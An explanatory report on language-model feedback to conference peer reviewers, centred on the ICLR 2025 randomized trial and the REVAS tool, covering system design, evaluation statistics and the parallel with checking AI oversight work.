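# Language models giving feedback on peer reviews, and what this teaches about checking alignment research

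## Peer review at conferences and the places where a language model can help

Review feedback consists of comments that a large language model (LLM) writes on a reviewer's report about a scientific paper. The reviewer can then revise the report before the paper's authors see it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest use so far, a randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The trial's system commented on 18,946 reviews in October and November 2024. About 27% of the reviewers who got comments revised their reviews.

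One ICLR reviewer complained that a paper's authors had tested their method mainly on a single family of language models. The reviewer wrote that the family was not a popular one, which made comparison with other methods hard, and that another family would have been an obvious candidate. The complaint didn't make clear what the authors should do, short of running the experiments again. The feedback system suggested that the reviewer ask why the authors had chosen that family and how the choice limited their results, which the authors could answer in writing. The system posted its comments underneath a review an hour after the reviewer submitted it, to leave time for fixing typos. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

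### How a large conference reviews papers

Computer science papers are often published at a conference and never in a journal. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that many of these conferences review full papers and that researchers often rank them equal to or above journals. The conferences discussed most often below are ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

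Authors upload their papers to OpenReview, a web platform where the conference also collects reviews and hosts the discussion. At conferences such as ICML, reviewers list their expertise and "bid" on the papers they would like to read, and the conference then assigns the papers. At ICLR 2025, each paper had four reviewers on average. Each reviewer filled in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gave scores, including an overall rating and their confidence in their review.

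Conferences hold reviews for a time before releasing them to authors. At ICLR 2025, reviews were due on 4 November 2024, most arrived two or three days earlier, and reviewers could edit them until 12 November. A language model can give reviewers feedback during this period. Once the conference releases the reviews, the authors write a rebuttal, the reviewers read it and discuss it with them, and some reviewers change their scores.

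An area chair oversees the reviews of a set of papers, which involves recruiting reviewers, checking the quality of their work, keeping the discussion going, and writing a "meta-review" that recommends a decision. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and take up borderline papers, and program chairs run the whole process. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs and four program chairs for 24,661 submissions, of which it accepted 26.6%. Each area chair had about 14 submissions on average. At four reviews a paper, that would mean checking the quality of more than fifty reviews on top of their other duties, so organizers might want a machine to make a first pass.

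### Growth in submissions and the strain on quality

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023, so the 2026 figure is nearly four times as high. ICLR grew by 47% in 2024 and by 61% in 2025, when it received 11,603 papers. For 2026 ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 for the main track that year. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

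The supply of reviewers has grown as well. ICML requires qualified authors to serve, and AAAI tripled its program committee to 28,000 people while its submissions doubled, so the number of papers per committee member fell. Inexperience is probably the harder problem at AAAI, because a committee that triples in a year must take in many people who have reviewed little. Verma points out that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, unpaid. Elsewhere, the complaint is about sheer numbers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, says it faces a "reviewing crisis" and has adopted a new policy for submissions from October 2026.

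Thakkar and colleagues collect several figures on the quality of peer reviews. In a survey of 11,800 researchers, 98% called peer review essential, but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received. Authors at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague, surface-level criticism. Typically, a reviewer calls a paper "not novel" without naming the earlier work. In another survey, of 1,106 researchers, 58% said they had received an unprofessional review. When NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

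These figures are good evidence that many reviews are poor, but weaker evidence that reviews have got worse, because none of them tracks quality over time and the NeurIPS experiment predates the recent boom. The NeurIPS chairs thought that their 2025 decisions were, on balance, in line with the standards of earlier years.

### Three uses of a language model

A model can write a review of the paper itself, called an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AAAI-26 pilot, in which 22,977 papers each received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Some AI reviews go only to the authors, before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) works this way, and *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that it was used on more than 4,700 submissions across ICML and STOC, a theoretical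 computer science conference.

A model can also help the reviewer by explaining a difficult passage, summarizing related work or polishing prose. Reviewers began using models this way before conferences offered such help. By one estimate, 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used an LLM to help draft their reviews. In 2026, ICML tested one policy that banned such help and another that allowed it within limits.

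Review feedback starts from what the reviewer has already written. Zou, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, promised reviewers that the ICLR system would neither write nor edit reviews. That system used both the paper and the review, while REVAS, the tool that ACL Rolling Review offers, uses only the reviewer's text. Neither tool proposes new criticisms of the paper, so a flaw that the reviewer overlooked will usually stay overlooked. Human reviewers overlook a good deal. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an error that the experimenters had inserted.

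A review checks a paper, so feedback on a review is a check on a check. People who study the oversight of AI have a reason to care about this, because oversight work needs checking too. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and oversight work consists of the evaluations, audits and reports that people use to judge whether an AI system, or the company that built it, is safe. When an evaluator tests a new model for dangerous abilities and writes up the result, for example, someone has to judge whether the write-up is sound. As AI systems do longer and more difficult tasks, people can check less of the work unaided. Methods that let them supervise it anyway, often with help from AI, are called scalable oversight.

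A model that comments on an evaluator's report and lets the evaluator decide what to change would do much the same job as the ICLR system. Nobody has tried this at a scale close to that of the ICLR trial, in which working experts wrote tens of thousands of real reviews and help was assigned at random.

### What a randomized trial can establish

Random assignment matters here because reviewers who respond to feedback differ from those who ignore it. Zou and Thakkar report in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that ICLR reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise their reviews, whether or not they had received feedback. Differences between revised and unrevised reviews will therefore partly reflect differences between early and late submitters. A randomized trial avoids this problem because the reviewers who get feedback and those who don't include about the same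 mix of organized and disorganized people, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the feedback.

Not everyone who draws feedback will receive it, though, and this is where an analysis can go wrong. Suppose a small conference has 200 reviews and draws lots so that 100 get feedback and 100 do not. In each group 20 reviews are already good, and the system leaves good reviews alone. The organizers later count how many reviewers reply to the authors' rebuttal. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

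| Group | Replies, good reviews | Replies, other reviews | Replies, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned no feedback | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Assigned feedback | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58 of 100 |

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to feedback with everyone assigned to no feedback, whatever happened afterwards. Here the figures are 58% for the feedback group and 50% for the no-feedback group, a gain of 8 percentage points.

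The 20 good reviews should stay in the feedback group, even though the system never sent their writers anything. Dropping them would remove the most diligent reviewers from only the feedback group. That would leave 40 replies out of 80, or 50%, the same rate as in the group without feedback, and make the feedback look useless.

A different shortcut, comparing reviewers who revised with those who ignored the feedback, errs in the opposite direction by overstating the effect. Suppose 20 of the 80 reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and 16 of those 20 (80%) later replied to the authors, compared with 24 of the 60 (40%) who ignored the feedback. Most of that gap reflects who chose to revise. The true effect of feedback across all 80 reviewers was 10 percentage points, an increase from 32 replies to 40.

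The intention-to-treat figure of 8 is lower than that 10 because it averages in 20 people who never received the feedback. Dividing 8 by the share who did receive it, 0.8, gives 10, provided that assignment alone changes nobody's behaviour.

In the ICLR trial, Thakkar and colleagues split the papers at random into three equal groups. In one group no reviews would get feedback, in another a random half would, and in the third all would. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group had 22,364. The system classified 2,692 reviews in the feedback group as needing no comments, and it withheld its comments on another 829 because they failed an automatic quality check. These 3,521 reviews make up about 16% of the feedback group. (Thakkar and colleagues write that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without feedback, but that is the share of all 44,831 reviews in the trial.)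 An intention-to-treat comparison includes all 3,521 in the feedback group, so it somewhat understates the effect of feedback on the reviewers who received it.

### Where conferences have used review feedback

The record of deployments is short:

- October to November 2024: ICLR 2025 ran its system on a random half of its reviews. The organizers posted results in April 2025, and a journal version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.
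- March 2026: ACL Rolling Review invited its reviewers to try REVAS, which researchers at TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, had built. Reviewers opt in by pasting the weaknesses section of a draft into the tool. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) gives the scale: 209 flagged comments in 120 reviews.
- May 2026: ACL Rolling Review offered an extended version, which also looks for 10 of the 17 lazy habits of argument that its reviewer guidelines warn against, such as dismissing a method as too simple. It planned to judge the tool partly by whether authors complain less about their reviews, but does not appear to have published results from that cycle.

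ICLR does not seem to have run its system again, and no public explanation has appeared. Its 2026 rules on LLMs required reviewers to disclose any use of them but did not mention feedback on reviews. The program chairs' retrospective on that year's process, which covered 76,139 reviews, did not mention it either. The chairs did run an automatic check on every review, using two detectors to look for machine-written text. If both marked a review as entirely LLM-generated, the chairs emailed the area chair, but the reviewer got no advice on how to improve it.

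ICLR went further for 2027. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must also submit the original, self-written assessment. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues offered authors one free run of PAT in September 2026 and kept the output from reviewers and area chairs. PAT gives authors feedback on their papers, not reviewers feedback on their reviews, so it is hardly a replacement for review feedback, and the chairs do not present it as one.

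NeurIPS is running a trial in 2026 of ways to assist reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work alone, use an LLM with little guidance, or use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. It is unclear from the public description whether the structured version includes comments on a finished draft. ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025 and tested its two policies in 2026. There is no sign that it has sent reviewers feedback on their reviews.

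Journals have mostly directed their tools at tasks other than helping referees improve their reports. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is bringing in an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound. *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025) announces a Springer Nature tool that checks manuscripts. *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) describes software from IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, that does examine referees' reports, but it looks for the same report sent in for several submissions, a mark of fraud. No journal seems to have announced a system that helps referees improve their reports, though a small pilot could easily have escaped notice. Even Kim and colleagues' survey of what venues had tried in 2025 and 2026 includes the ICLR system but omits REVAS.

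## Deciding what to flag and building the feedback system

A language model can give useful feedback on reviews only if someone has specified what counts as a bad review comment. To decide what the Review Feedback Agent should flag at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues drew on the reviewer guidelines of several AI conferences and on earlier lists of lazy reviewing habits. They chose three targets: vague comments, points that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks.

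### What the ICLR system looks for

Most of the instructions deal with vague comments. A comment counts as specific if the reviewer says where in the paper the problem occurs, states it explicitly, explains why it matters, and gives examples of what is wrong and what would fix it. A reviewer who writes only that a paper "needs polishing" should be asked to point out some sentences that are hard to follow. Under a separate rule, a reviewer who complains about novelty should name the closest earlier papers and say how the new one resembles or differs from them.

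The model needs more certainty to flag a point that the paper already answers. Misinformed review points include these, as well as stated weaknesses that are wrong or rest on a false premise about the paper. Thakkar and colleagues told the model to comment only when certain of the reviewer's error, to quote the relevant passage word for word, and to phrase the correction as a question. This caution makes sense because a reviewer who trusts a false correction may delete a valid criticism, whereas a needless request for detail only wastes a minute of the reviewer's time. But it also meant that the model seldom flagged misunderstandings.

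Unprofessional remarks are mainly attacks on the authors' character, knowledge or experience. One worked example fits this category poorly. A reviewer writes that a method will "NEVER" work well in high dimensions and cites four papers that avoid it for that reason. The recommended response is to recast this as a concern about scalability. But the reviewer made a technical claim and gave evidence for it, so softer wording could give the authors less information.

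The agent ignores summaries, praise, typos and anything about scores. It also doesn't comment on clear questions, since reviewers can use a question to express honest confusion without telling the authors what to do. Its instructions contain repeated warnings against nitpicking, such as "We do NOT want to annoy reviewers with unnecessary feedback!"

Thakkar and colleagues wanted the agent to improve the points already in a review without adding new ideas. This is difficult because the easiest way to make a vague criticism concrete is to supply the missing content. One reviewer had complained that a paper applied its method to image classification and neglected other visual tasks. The agent suggested asking how the method might extend to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and it worded both questions in full. The reviewer pasted them into the review unchanged. The paper's authors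 therefore received two questions written by a model, although Zou had promised that the system would not write reviews.

### Five model calls and four tests

The agent receives the text of the paper and the review. A software library extracts the paper's text from the PDF, so the models get figure captions but not the figures. Thakkar and colleagues withheld the reviewer's scores, so the agent cannot detect when a reviewer gives a harsh rating but only mild criticism.

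A single call to a language model did not reliably produce good suggestions in the right format. The agent therefore makes five calls, each with its own job:

1. Two "actors" each read the paper and the review and draft a list of suggestions. They share the same instructions, so their lists differ only through the randomness in the model's output. Thakkar and colleagues wanted the variety.
2. An "aggregator" merges the lists. Where two suggestions overlap it keeps the better one, and it drops any that seem unnecessary.
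3. A "critic" checks every quotation and factual claim against the paper, then corrects or removes the mistakes. It also deletes suggestions that nitpick or merely praise the reviewer.
4. A "formatter" sets out what remains in pairs, each with a comment from the review and the suggestion about it.

All five calls went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now about two and a half years old. Thakkar and colleagues picked it after a blind comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With P for the paper, R for the review and F for the feedback, the procedure is:

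```
repeat up to 2 times:
    F1 = Actor1(P, R)
    F2 = Actor2(P, R)
    F  = Aggregator(F1, F2)
    F  = Critic(F)
    F  = Formatter(F)
    if F passes all four reliability tests:
        post F and stop
post nothing
```

The aggregator and the critic also receive the paper, the review and the actors' instructions, which the shorthand omits. The critic needs the paper to check quotations.

The worked examples in the instructions show how small the difference can be between a useful suggestion and a nitpick. In one of the actors' examples, a reviewer says that, by ICLR's standards, a paper's novelty is limited, and the right response is to ask for the closest earlier work. In one of the critic's examples, a reviewer doubts a paper's novelty but gives a reason, that the algorithm seems to combine two known components. Here the critic should delete a very similar suggestion. It is unclear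 whether a model can apply this distinction consistently across thousands of reviews.

Before posting anything, the agent runs its reliability tests, which are automatic checks that the feedback must pass. Language models carry these out too.

| Test | Feedback that would fail |
|---|---|
| It suggests an improvement | The feedback only calls the reviewer's question a good one |
| It addresses the reviewer | The feedback tells the authors how to strengthen their paper |
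| It adds something new | The reviewer asks what a phrase means, and the feedback advises asking the authors what it means |
| It has the right format | A suggestion appears without the comment it belongs to |

None of the four tests checks whether a suggestion is true, although Thakkar and colleagues present them as a protection against hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. A polite, well-formatted suggestion based on a misreading of the paper would pass all four, so accuracy depends on the actors' caution and on the critic.

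If the feedback fails a test, the agent reruns the whole pipeline, and if the new feedback also fails, it sends nothing. In the trial, this happened for about 4% of the reviews for which the agent had suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues do not report how many failed the first time. The share must lie between 4% (if every review that failed once failed again) and about 20% (if the two attempts were independent, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Sending nothing is a sensible default because it leaves the reviewer no worse off than without the system.

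Thakkar and colleagues refined the agent's instructions using 50 reviews from ICLR 2024 that they considered poor. They ran the agent, read its feedback, revised the instructions and repeated this until the feedback looked good for all 50 reviews and passed every test. The perfect score on those reviews is therefore no evidence of how the agent would perform on new ones. Because the set contained only poor reviews, it also could not show how often the agent would give unnecessary feedback on reviews that were fine. In the trial, the agent made no suggestions for 12% of the reviews in the feedback group.

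Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents, or roughly $11,000 for the whole feedback group. At the same price, ICLR could have covered all 76,139 of its 2026 reviews for about $38,000. Cost is unlikely to be why other conferences haven't copied the system.

### One comment from start to finish

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A reviewer of a paper on this method objected that three of the paper's theorems required "interpolation", which "is considered a strong assumption". Roughly, interpolation means that one setting of the model's parameters is best for every device. That may fail when the devices hold very different data.

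Thakkar and colleagues publish the comment, the suggestion and the revision but not the drafts in between, though the instructions make it fairly clear how the suggestion was produced. The comment names the theorems and the problem, so it meets two of the conditions for being specific. It does not explain why the assumption hurts this particular paper or say what the authors could do about it. At least one actor must have flagged those gaps. The critic had no quotation to verify and evidently did not classify the point as trivial.

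The reviewer received a suggestion to explain why the assumption was a problem in this context, say whether it was unlikely to hold for some kinds of federated learning, and propose ways for the authors to relax or justify it. The suggestion passed the reliability tests because it addressed the reviewer and added to what was in the comment. It was three sentences long, and the instructions allow at most two, but no test measures length.

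The reviewer then rewrote the comment at several times its original length. The new version conceded that the paper explains when the assumption holds, and it cited two earlier works that go beyond the assumption, one of which analyzes the general case without it. It asked the authors to describe how their algorithm behaves without interpolation, or to say what makes the proof hard to extend. It also made the criticism milder by describing the issue as a direction for future work.

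The reviewer supplied all the technical knowledge in the revision, and the agent only prompted for it. This is how the system should work, but it depends on a reviewer who knows the literature and has time to write it up. In the image classification case, the same kind of prompt led the reviewer to add only two pasted questions.

### REVAS and the habits it looks for

REVAS, the tool at ACL Rolling Review, runs only when the reviewer opens it through a link in the review form. It scores each paragraph of the pasted draft and explains what is missing. The reviewer can then revise and run the check again as often as they like.

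In March 2026 the tool scored comments on four general qualities: actionability (whether the authors can tell what to do next), grounding (whether the comment points to a specific part of the paper), verifiability (whether the reviewer backs up their claims), and helpfulness (an overall rating). By November 2026, the REVAS website listed tone instead of helpfulness.

The check for lazy habits, added in May, works differently. The reviewer guidelines of ACL Rolling Review list common criticisms that often do not hold up and explain why. For example, a simple method is not a weakness, because simple solutions break less easily and are easier to deploy. A result that seems obvious afterwards may never have been tested empirically. Requests for further experiments belong among the suggestions unless the paper's claims depend on them. Under the guidelines, a comment of this sort can still point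 to a real problem, so a flag means only that the reviewer should reconsider it. By November, REVAS covered 13 of these habits.

A specific comment can still be a poor reason to reject a paper, so the ICLR agent and REVAS could give conflicting advice. Suppose a reviewer writes that the experiments are too limited. The ICLR agent would probably recommend naming the missing datasets or baselines (methods to compare against), since suggestions of this kind were the second most common in the trial. The reviewer might then produce a precise list of extra experiments, which REVAS advises reviewers not to count as a weakness. The ICLR agent does ask why a problem matters, but it has no rule for separating necessary experiments from desirable ones.

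REVAS runs on computers at MBZUAI, and its operators send nothing to commercial AI companies. The November version lets reviewers attach the paper, a feature still being tested. ACL Rolling Review does not use the tool's output in its decisions, but its review form asks about the use of AI tools, and authors can see the answer.

The evidence so far is weak. ACL Rolling Review reports that the 120 reviews with flagged comments in March 2026 improved after reviewers edited them, but REVAS scored the reviews both before and after the edits. Reviewers saw which qualities had scored low and revised accordingly. Adding a section number to a weak objection might be enough to raise its grounding score. There was also no comparison group, and reviewers who volunteer for advice are probably more willing than most to revise.

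ACL Rolling Review acknowledged that it needed a wider evaluation. The May cycle was large enough for one, with about 17,000 submissions according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), but no results from it have appeared. An earlier check by the builders, on 700 human-labelled comments, was "promising", but the announcement gives no figures.

### Doing the job with smaller models

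The qualities that REVAS first scored come from *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025), a study of what makes a review comment useful to authors. Three people rated each of 1,430 comments from one to five on the four qualities. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.61 for actionability but only 0.44 for grounding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also collected politeness ratings at first, but dropped them because nearly all the comments were acceptably polite. REVAS may therefore rarely need to flag tone.

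Sadallah and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate another 10,000 comments and used these ratings to train much smaller models. The best small model reached an average agreement of 0.47 with the human ratings, against 0.37 for GPT-4o. The comparison slightly favors the small models, because GPT-4o was given worked examples when it produced the training data but not in the final test. A university can run a model of this size itself, which matters because submissions are confidential and the ACL's ethics policy forbids uploading them to services that do not protect privacy. The ICLR agent, by contrast, used a commercial model for every paper it processed.

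In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that small open models did badly when simply asked to spot the reviewing problems described in the ACL Rolling Review guidelines. The team, which included Sadallah's co-author Iryna Gurevych, therefore broke the task into pieces. For each of the 25 problems, a model answers yes, no or not relevant to ten questions about a passage, such as whether it requests an experiment. A conventional statistical classifier then turns the answers into labels.

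They judged the method by combining precision P, the share of flags that are right, with recall R, the share of real problems that the system flags. The measure they used counts precision more heavily, since false alarms would cost the tool its reviewers' trust:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Their method scored 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the best model without training. This is a large gain, but the system is still far from dependable. People also find the task hard, and the researchers' annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, at 0.53 on a similar scale.

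Purkayastha and colleagues drafted a feedback template for each problem. A model adapts the template to the passage, generates several versions and combines the best ones over several rounds, a method called a genetic algorithm. The score used to choose the best versions favors readability and closeness to the template. Without such constraints, at least 41% of the outputs from the leading open models they tried rewrote or extended the review, and at least 23% addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer. The ICLR agent has a reliability test for the second mistake.

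PhD students then used the system to rewrite 50 reviews. The number of detected problems fell by 85.2% for two students who saw only the labels, and by 92.4% for two others who also saw written feedback. Most of the drop therefore came from telling the students which bad habit a review showed. Senior students who compared the rewrites usually preferred those made with the written feedback, and called them more constructive in 85% of comparisons. However, the rewriters were paid volunteers working on other people's reviews, and they acted on 96% of the feedback, a much higher share than ICLR's reviewers did.

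### Choices for a builder

The ICLR agent and REVAS differ on nearly every practical decision:

| | ICLR 2025 agent | REVAS |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once, after submission | On a draft, any number of times |
| Start | Automatic | Reviewer opts in |
| Paper | Full text | Optional, in testing |
| Who sees the feedback | Reviewer and program chairs | Reviewer |
| Average per review | 3.7 suggestions | 1.7 flagged comments (March 2026) |

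**Timing.** *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) distinguishes feedback on a complete review from suggestions during drafting. Waiting for the complete review lets reviewers form their own view of the paper first and preserves the original review, which is needed to measure the feedback's effect. But by then the reviewer thinks the job is done, and ICLR reviewers complained about the timing. Feedback on a draft arrives while the reviewer is still working, but the reviewer can keep editing until the flags disappear, and the quickest way to remove a flag is to delete the criticism.

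Careless reviewers are the least likely to ask for help, so an opt-in tool will tend to miss the worst reviews. Automatic feedback reaches those reviewers, though they can still ignore it, and it makes a randomized trial easy. Organizers can also test an opt-in tool by inviting a random half of the reviewers and comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they used the tool, but low uptake would make the effect hard to detect. The main argument for opt-in is that reviewers are volunteers, and unrequested criticism may irritate them. A new tool with an unknown error rate should perhaps start as opt-in.

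**Whether to include the paper.** A system given only the review can detect that a comment is vague but not that it is false. To catch misinformed comments, it needs at least part of the paper, which puts confidentiality at risk and raises costs. Four of the ICLR agent's five calls include the whole paper, which probably accounts for most of the 50 cents. Including only the abstract is a cheap compromise, though it won't settle a question about a proof. In one of Purkayastha and colleagues' examples, a reviewer objects that a paper tested only one language model, and the system can point out that the abstract lists five.

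**Who sees the feedback.** ICLR hid its suggestions from area chairs and kept them out of acceptance decisions. An area chair with dozens of reviews to check might well want to see them. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) interviewed ICLR area chairs and asked them to rank a set of tools, including one that checks reviews against conference standards. But once area chairs can see the flags, the feedback also grades the reviewer. A false flag could then damage a reviewer's standing or lead the chair to discount a sound review. Keeping the feedback private seems the better default until someone has measured how often the flags are wrong.

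**How many suggestions.** The ICLR agent made between 1 and 17 suggestions per review. More suggestions catch more problems but also raise more false alarms, as Purkayastha and colleagues' system shows. At its most cautious setting, the system has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.24, so for every 100 real problems it would find 24 and raise about 3 false alarms. At its most liberal setting, with a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.67, it would find 67 but raise more than 90 false alarms, which few volunteers would put up with for long. The ICLR instructions discourage trivial suggestions but set no maximum. A limit of three or four would be easy to impose, but the agent would then need to rank its suggestions by importance, which none of its five calls does.

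## Counting how many suggestions reviewers accept

Reviewers at ICLR 2025 incorporated 12,222 of the feedback agent's 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5%. A suggestion counted as incorporated if some part of it clearly appeared in the updated review. Thakkar and colleagues also report that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after getting feedback, and that these reviewers incorporated 69% of their suggestions on average. The 17.5% figure is lower because it also includes suggestions sent to reviewers who didn't update their reviews. All the trial's counts below come from the team's April 2025 preprint.

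### How the trial assigned feedback

The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, excluding papers that ICLR rejected without review. A third of the papers had all their reviews selected for feedback, a third had half, and a third had none, so each review had a 50% chance of selection.

Splitting by paper lets researchers study outcomes for a whole paper, such as acceptance. The group in which half the reviews got feedback also lets them check whether feedback on one review influenced the paper's other reviewers. If it did, the control reviews in this group would differ from reviews of papers with no feedback. Thakkar and colleagues pool the two kinds of control review and do not report the comparison. The omission probably matters little for updates made before the reviews became public, since the other reviewers could not see the feedback.

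A review counts as updated if its edit distance from the original is above 5. Edit distance is usually the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The threshold excludes typo corrections and changed scores, but adding a single six-letter word would pass it. For control reviews, Thakkar and colleagues counted only edits made at least an hour after submission, because that is when feedback would have arrived. Without this rule, the quick corrections that many people make just after submitting would have counted as updates in the control group.

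### What the three percentages measure

| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews assigned to feedback | 22,467 | 50.1% of all reviews |
| Reviews that received feedback | 18,946 | 84.3% of those assigned |
| Reviews updated after feedback | 5,031 | 26.6% of those that received it, 22.4% of those assigned |
| Updated reviews with at least one incorporated suggestion | about 4,480 | 89% of those updated, 23.6% of those that received feedback |
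| Suggestions sent | 69,836 | 3.7 per review |
| Suggestions sent to reviews that were later updated | 18,322 | 26.2% of suggestions sent |
| Suggestions incorporated | 12,222 | 66.7% of those sent to updated reviews, 17.5% of all |
| *Control reviews updated* | *2,103* | *9.4% of 22,364* |

An organizer can learn from the 26.6% how often reviewers change a review after getting feedback. It is a share of reviews, although both the preprint and the blog post by Zou and Thakkar call it a share of reviewers. Many people reviewed several papers, so the share of reviewers who updated at least one review could be higher or lower. Thakkar and colleagues did not store reviewers' identities, so no one can calculate that share from their data.

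The 17.5% is the share of the agent's output that visibly affected a review, so it is the figure to use for judging the cost. (The preprint's text gives 17.7%, but its counts come to 17.5%.) At about 50 cents for each review in the feedback group, ICLR paid roughly 92 cents per incorporated suggestion.

The 69% covers only reviewers who updated their reviews, so it is weak evidence of how good a typical suggestion was. A reviewer who found every suggestion useless would usually leave the review unchanged and so not be counted. Nearly three quarters of the suggestions went to reviews that nobody updated.

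Even among updated reviews, the acceptance rate depends on how you average it. Suppose one reviewer gets a single suggestion and uses it, while another gets five and uses three. Averaging their individual rates, 100% and 60%, gives 80%. Pooling their suggestions gives four out of six, or 67%. Thakkar and colleagues' 69.3% is an average of individual rates, and the pooled figure is 66.7%. This small gap implies that reviewers with short lists used a larger share of their suggestions.

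### How many updates the feedback caused

Some reviewers would have revised without any prompting, as 9.4% of the control group did. Thakkar and colleagues subtract this from 26.6% and get a difference of roughly 17 percentage points. But the 26.6% covers only reviews that received feedback, whereas the 9.4% covers the entire control group, including the reviews that the agent would have left alone. An intention-to-treat comparison puts everyone assigned to feedback in the denominator:

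$$\frac{5{,}031}{22{,}467} - \frac{2{,}103}{22{,}364} = 22.4\% - 9.4\% = 13.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

Thakkar and colleagues do use this wider definition of the feedback group when they compare the length of reviews and rebuttals.

The 13-point effect is a minimum, because the 5,031 updates exclude any made to the 3,521 assigned reviews that got no feedback. The preprint does not report how many of those reviewers updated their reviews. If they did so at the control group's rate, they would add about 330 updates and raise the effect to 14.5 points. The effect would reach 17 points only if they updated as often as the reviewers who received feedback, which is hard to believe.

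The 17-point figure can still be right as an answer to the narrower question of how much feedback changed the behaviour of those who received it. Dividing 14.5 by 0.843, the share of assigned reviews that received feedback, gives about 17. That is a reasonable figure for recipients if the 3,521 reviews that the agent left alone were about as likely to change as the average control review. If none of them changed, the same division gives 15.4. The agent judged most of these reviews good enough already, so they may have changed less often than the average control review because little was left to fix, or more often because their writers were careful people who like to reread their work. Anyone with the trial's data could settle this by counting the updates to these reviews.

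Chance adds little uncertainty to the 13 points. If the reviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12.3 to 13.7. Reviews of the same paper or by the same person are not independent, but even an interval twice as wide would run only from 11.7 to 14.3.

On these figures, feedback caused between 2,900 and 3,250 of the 5,031 updates, and roughly 35% to 42% would have happened anyway. Each additional updated review cost ICLR between $3.50 and $4. Without a control group, the organizers might have credited the agent with all 5,031. ACL Rolling Review has no control group for REVAS, and it has not published a count of accepted suggestions either.

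The comparison also can't separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of receiving it. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* reproduces the email sent to reviewers, which had the subject line "Feedback on your review" and was sent in the name of the Associate Program Chair. A message like that might send some people back to their review regardless of the email's content. A third arm that received only a standard reminder to be specific would have measured this with almost no extra work.

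Reviewers in the control group could also have asked a chatbot of their own to comment on a draft. When ICML banned LLM use for some of its reviewers in 2026, 22.5% of those reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they had used one anyway. The ICLR trial therefore measures what official feedback adds to whatever help reviewers were already getting, which is probably what conference organizers want to know.

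### Reviewers with reviews in both groups

Thakkar and colleagues drew lots over papers and reviews, never over reviewers. ICLR (2025) counted 18,325 reviewers, who reviewed 2.6 papers each on average, so many of them must have had some reviews in the feedback group and others in the control group. Since each review had an even chance of selection, a person with *k* reviews would land in both groups with probability

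$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

That is 50% for someone with two reviews, 75% with three and 88% with four. The preprint does not discuss this overlap.

The randomization still holds, but the overlap lets feedback leak into the control group. A reviewer who is asked on Monday to name the missing baselines in one review might add baselines on Tuesday to another review that got no feedback. That edit counts as a control update, so it raises the 9.4% and makes the feedback look less effective than it was. At most, if every control update happened this way, the effect would be 22 points instead of 13.

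Leakage could also push the estimate up. A reviewer who gets feedback on one review before writing the next may write the next one more carefully and have less reason to revise it. Or they may spend their spare hour on the review with suggestions and neglect the other. Either would lower the control group's update rate and exaggerate the effect on updating. (Better first drafts in the control group would, however, hide some of the feedback's benefit to quality.)

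The Tuesday edit seems the most likely of these possibilities. Most reviews arrived two or three days before the deadline, so probably many reviewers had written all their reviews before they read any feedback. That would make 13 points an underestimate, but nobody can check without knowing which reviews came from the same person.

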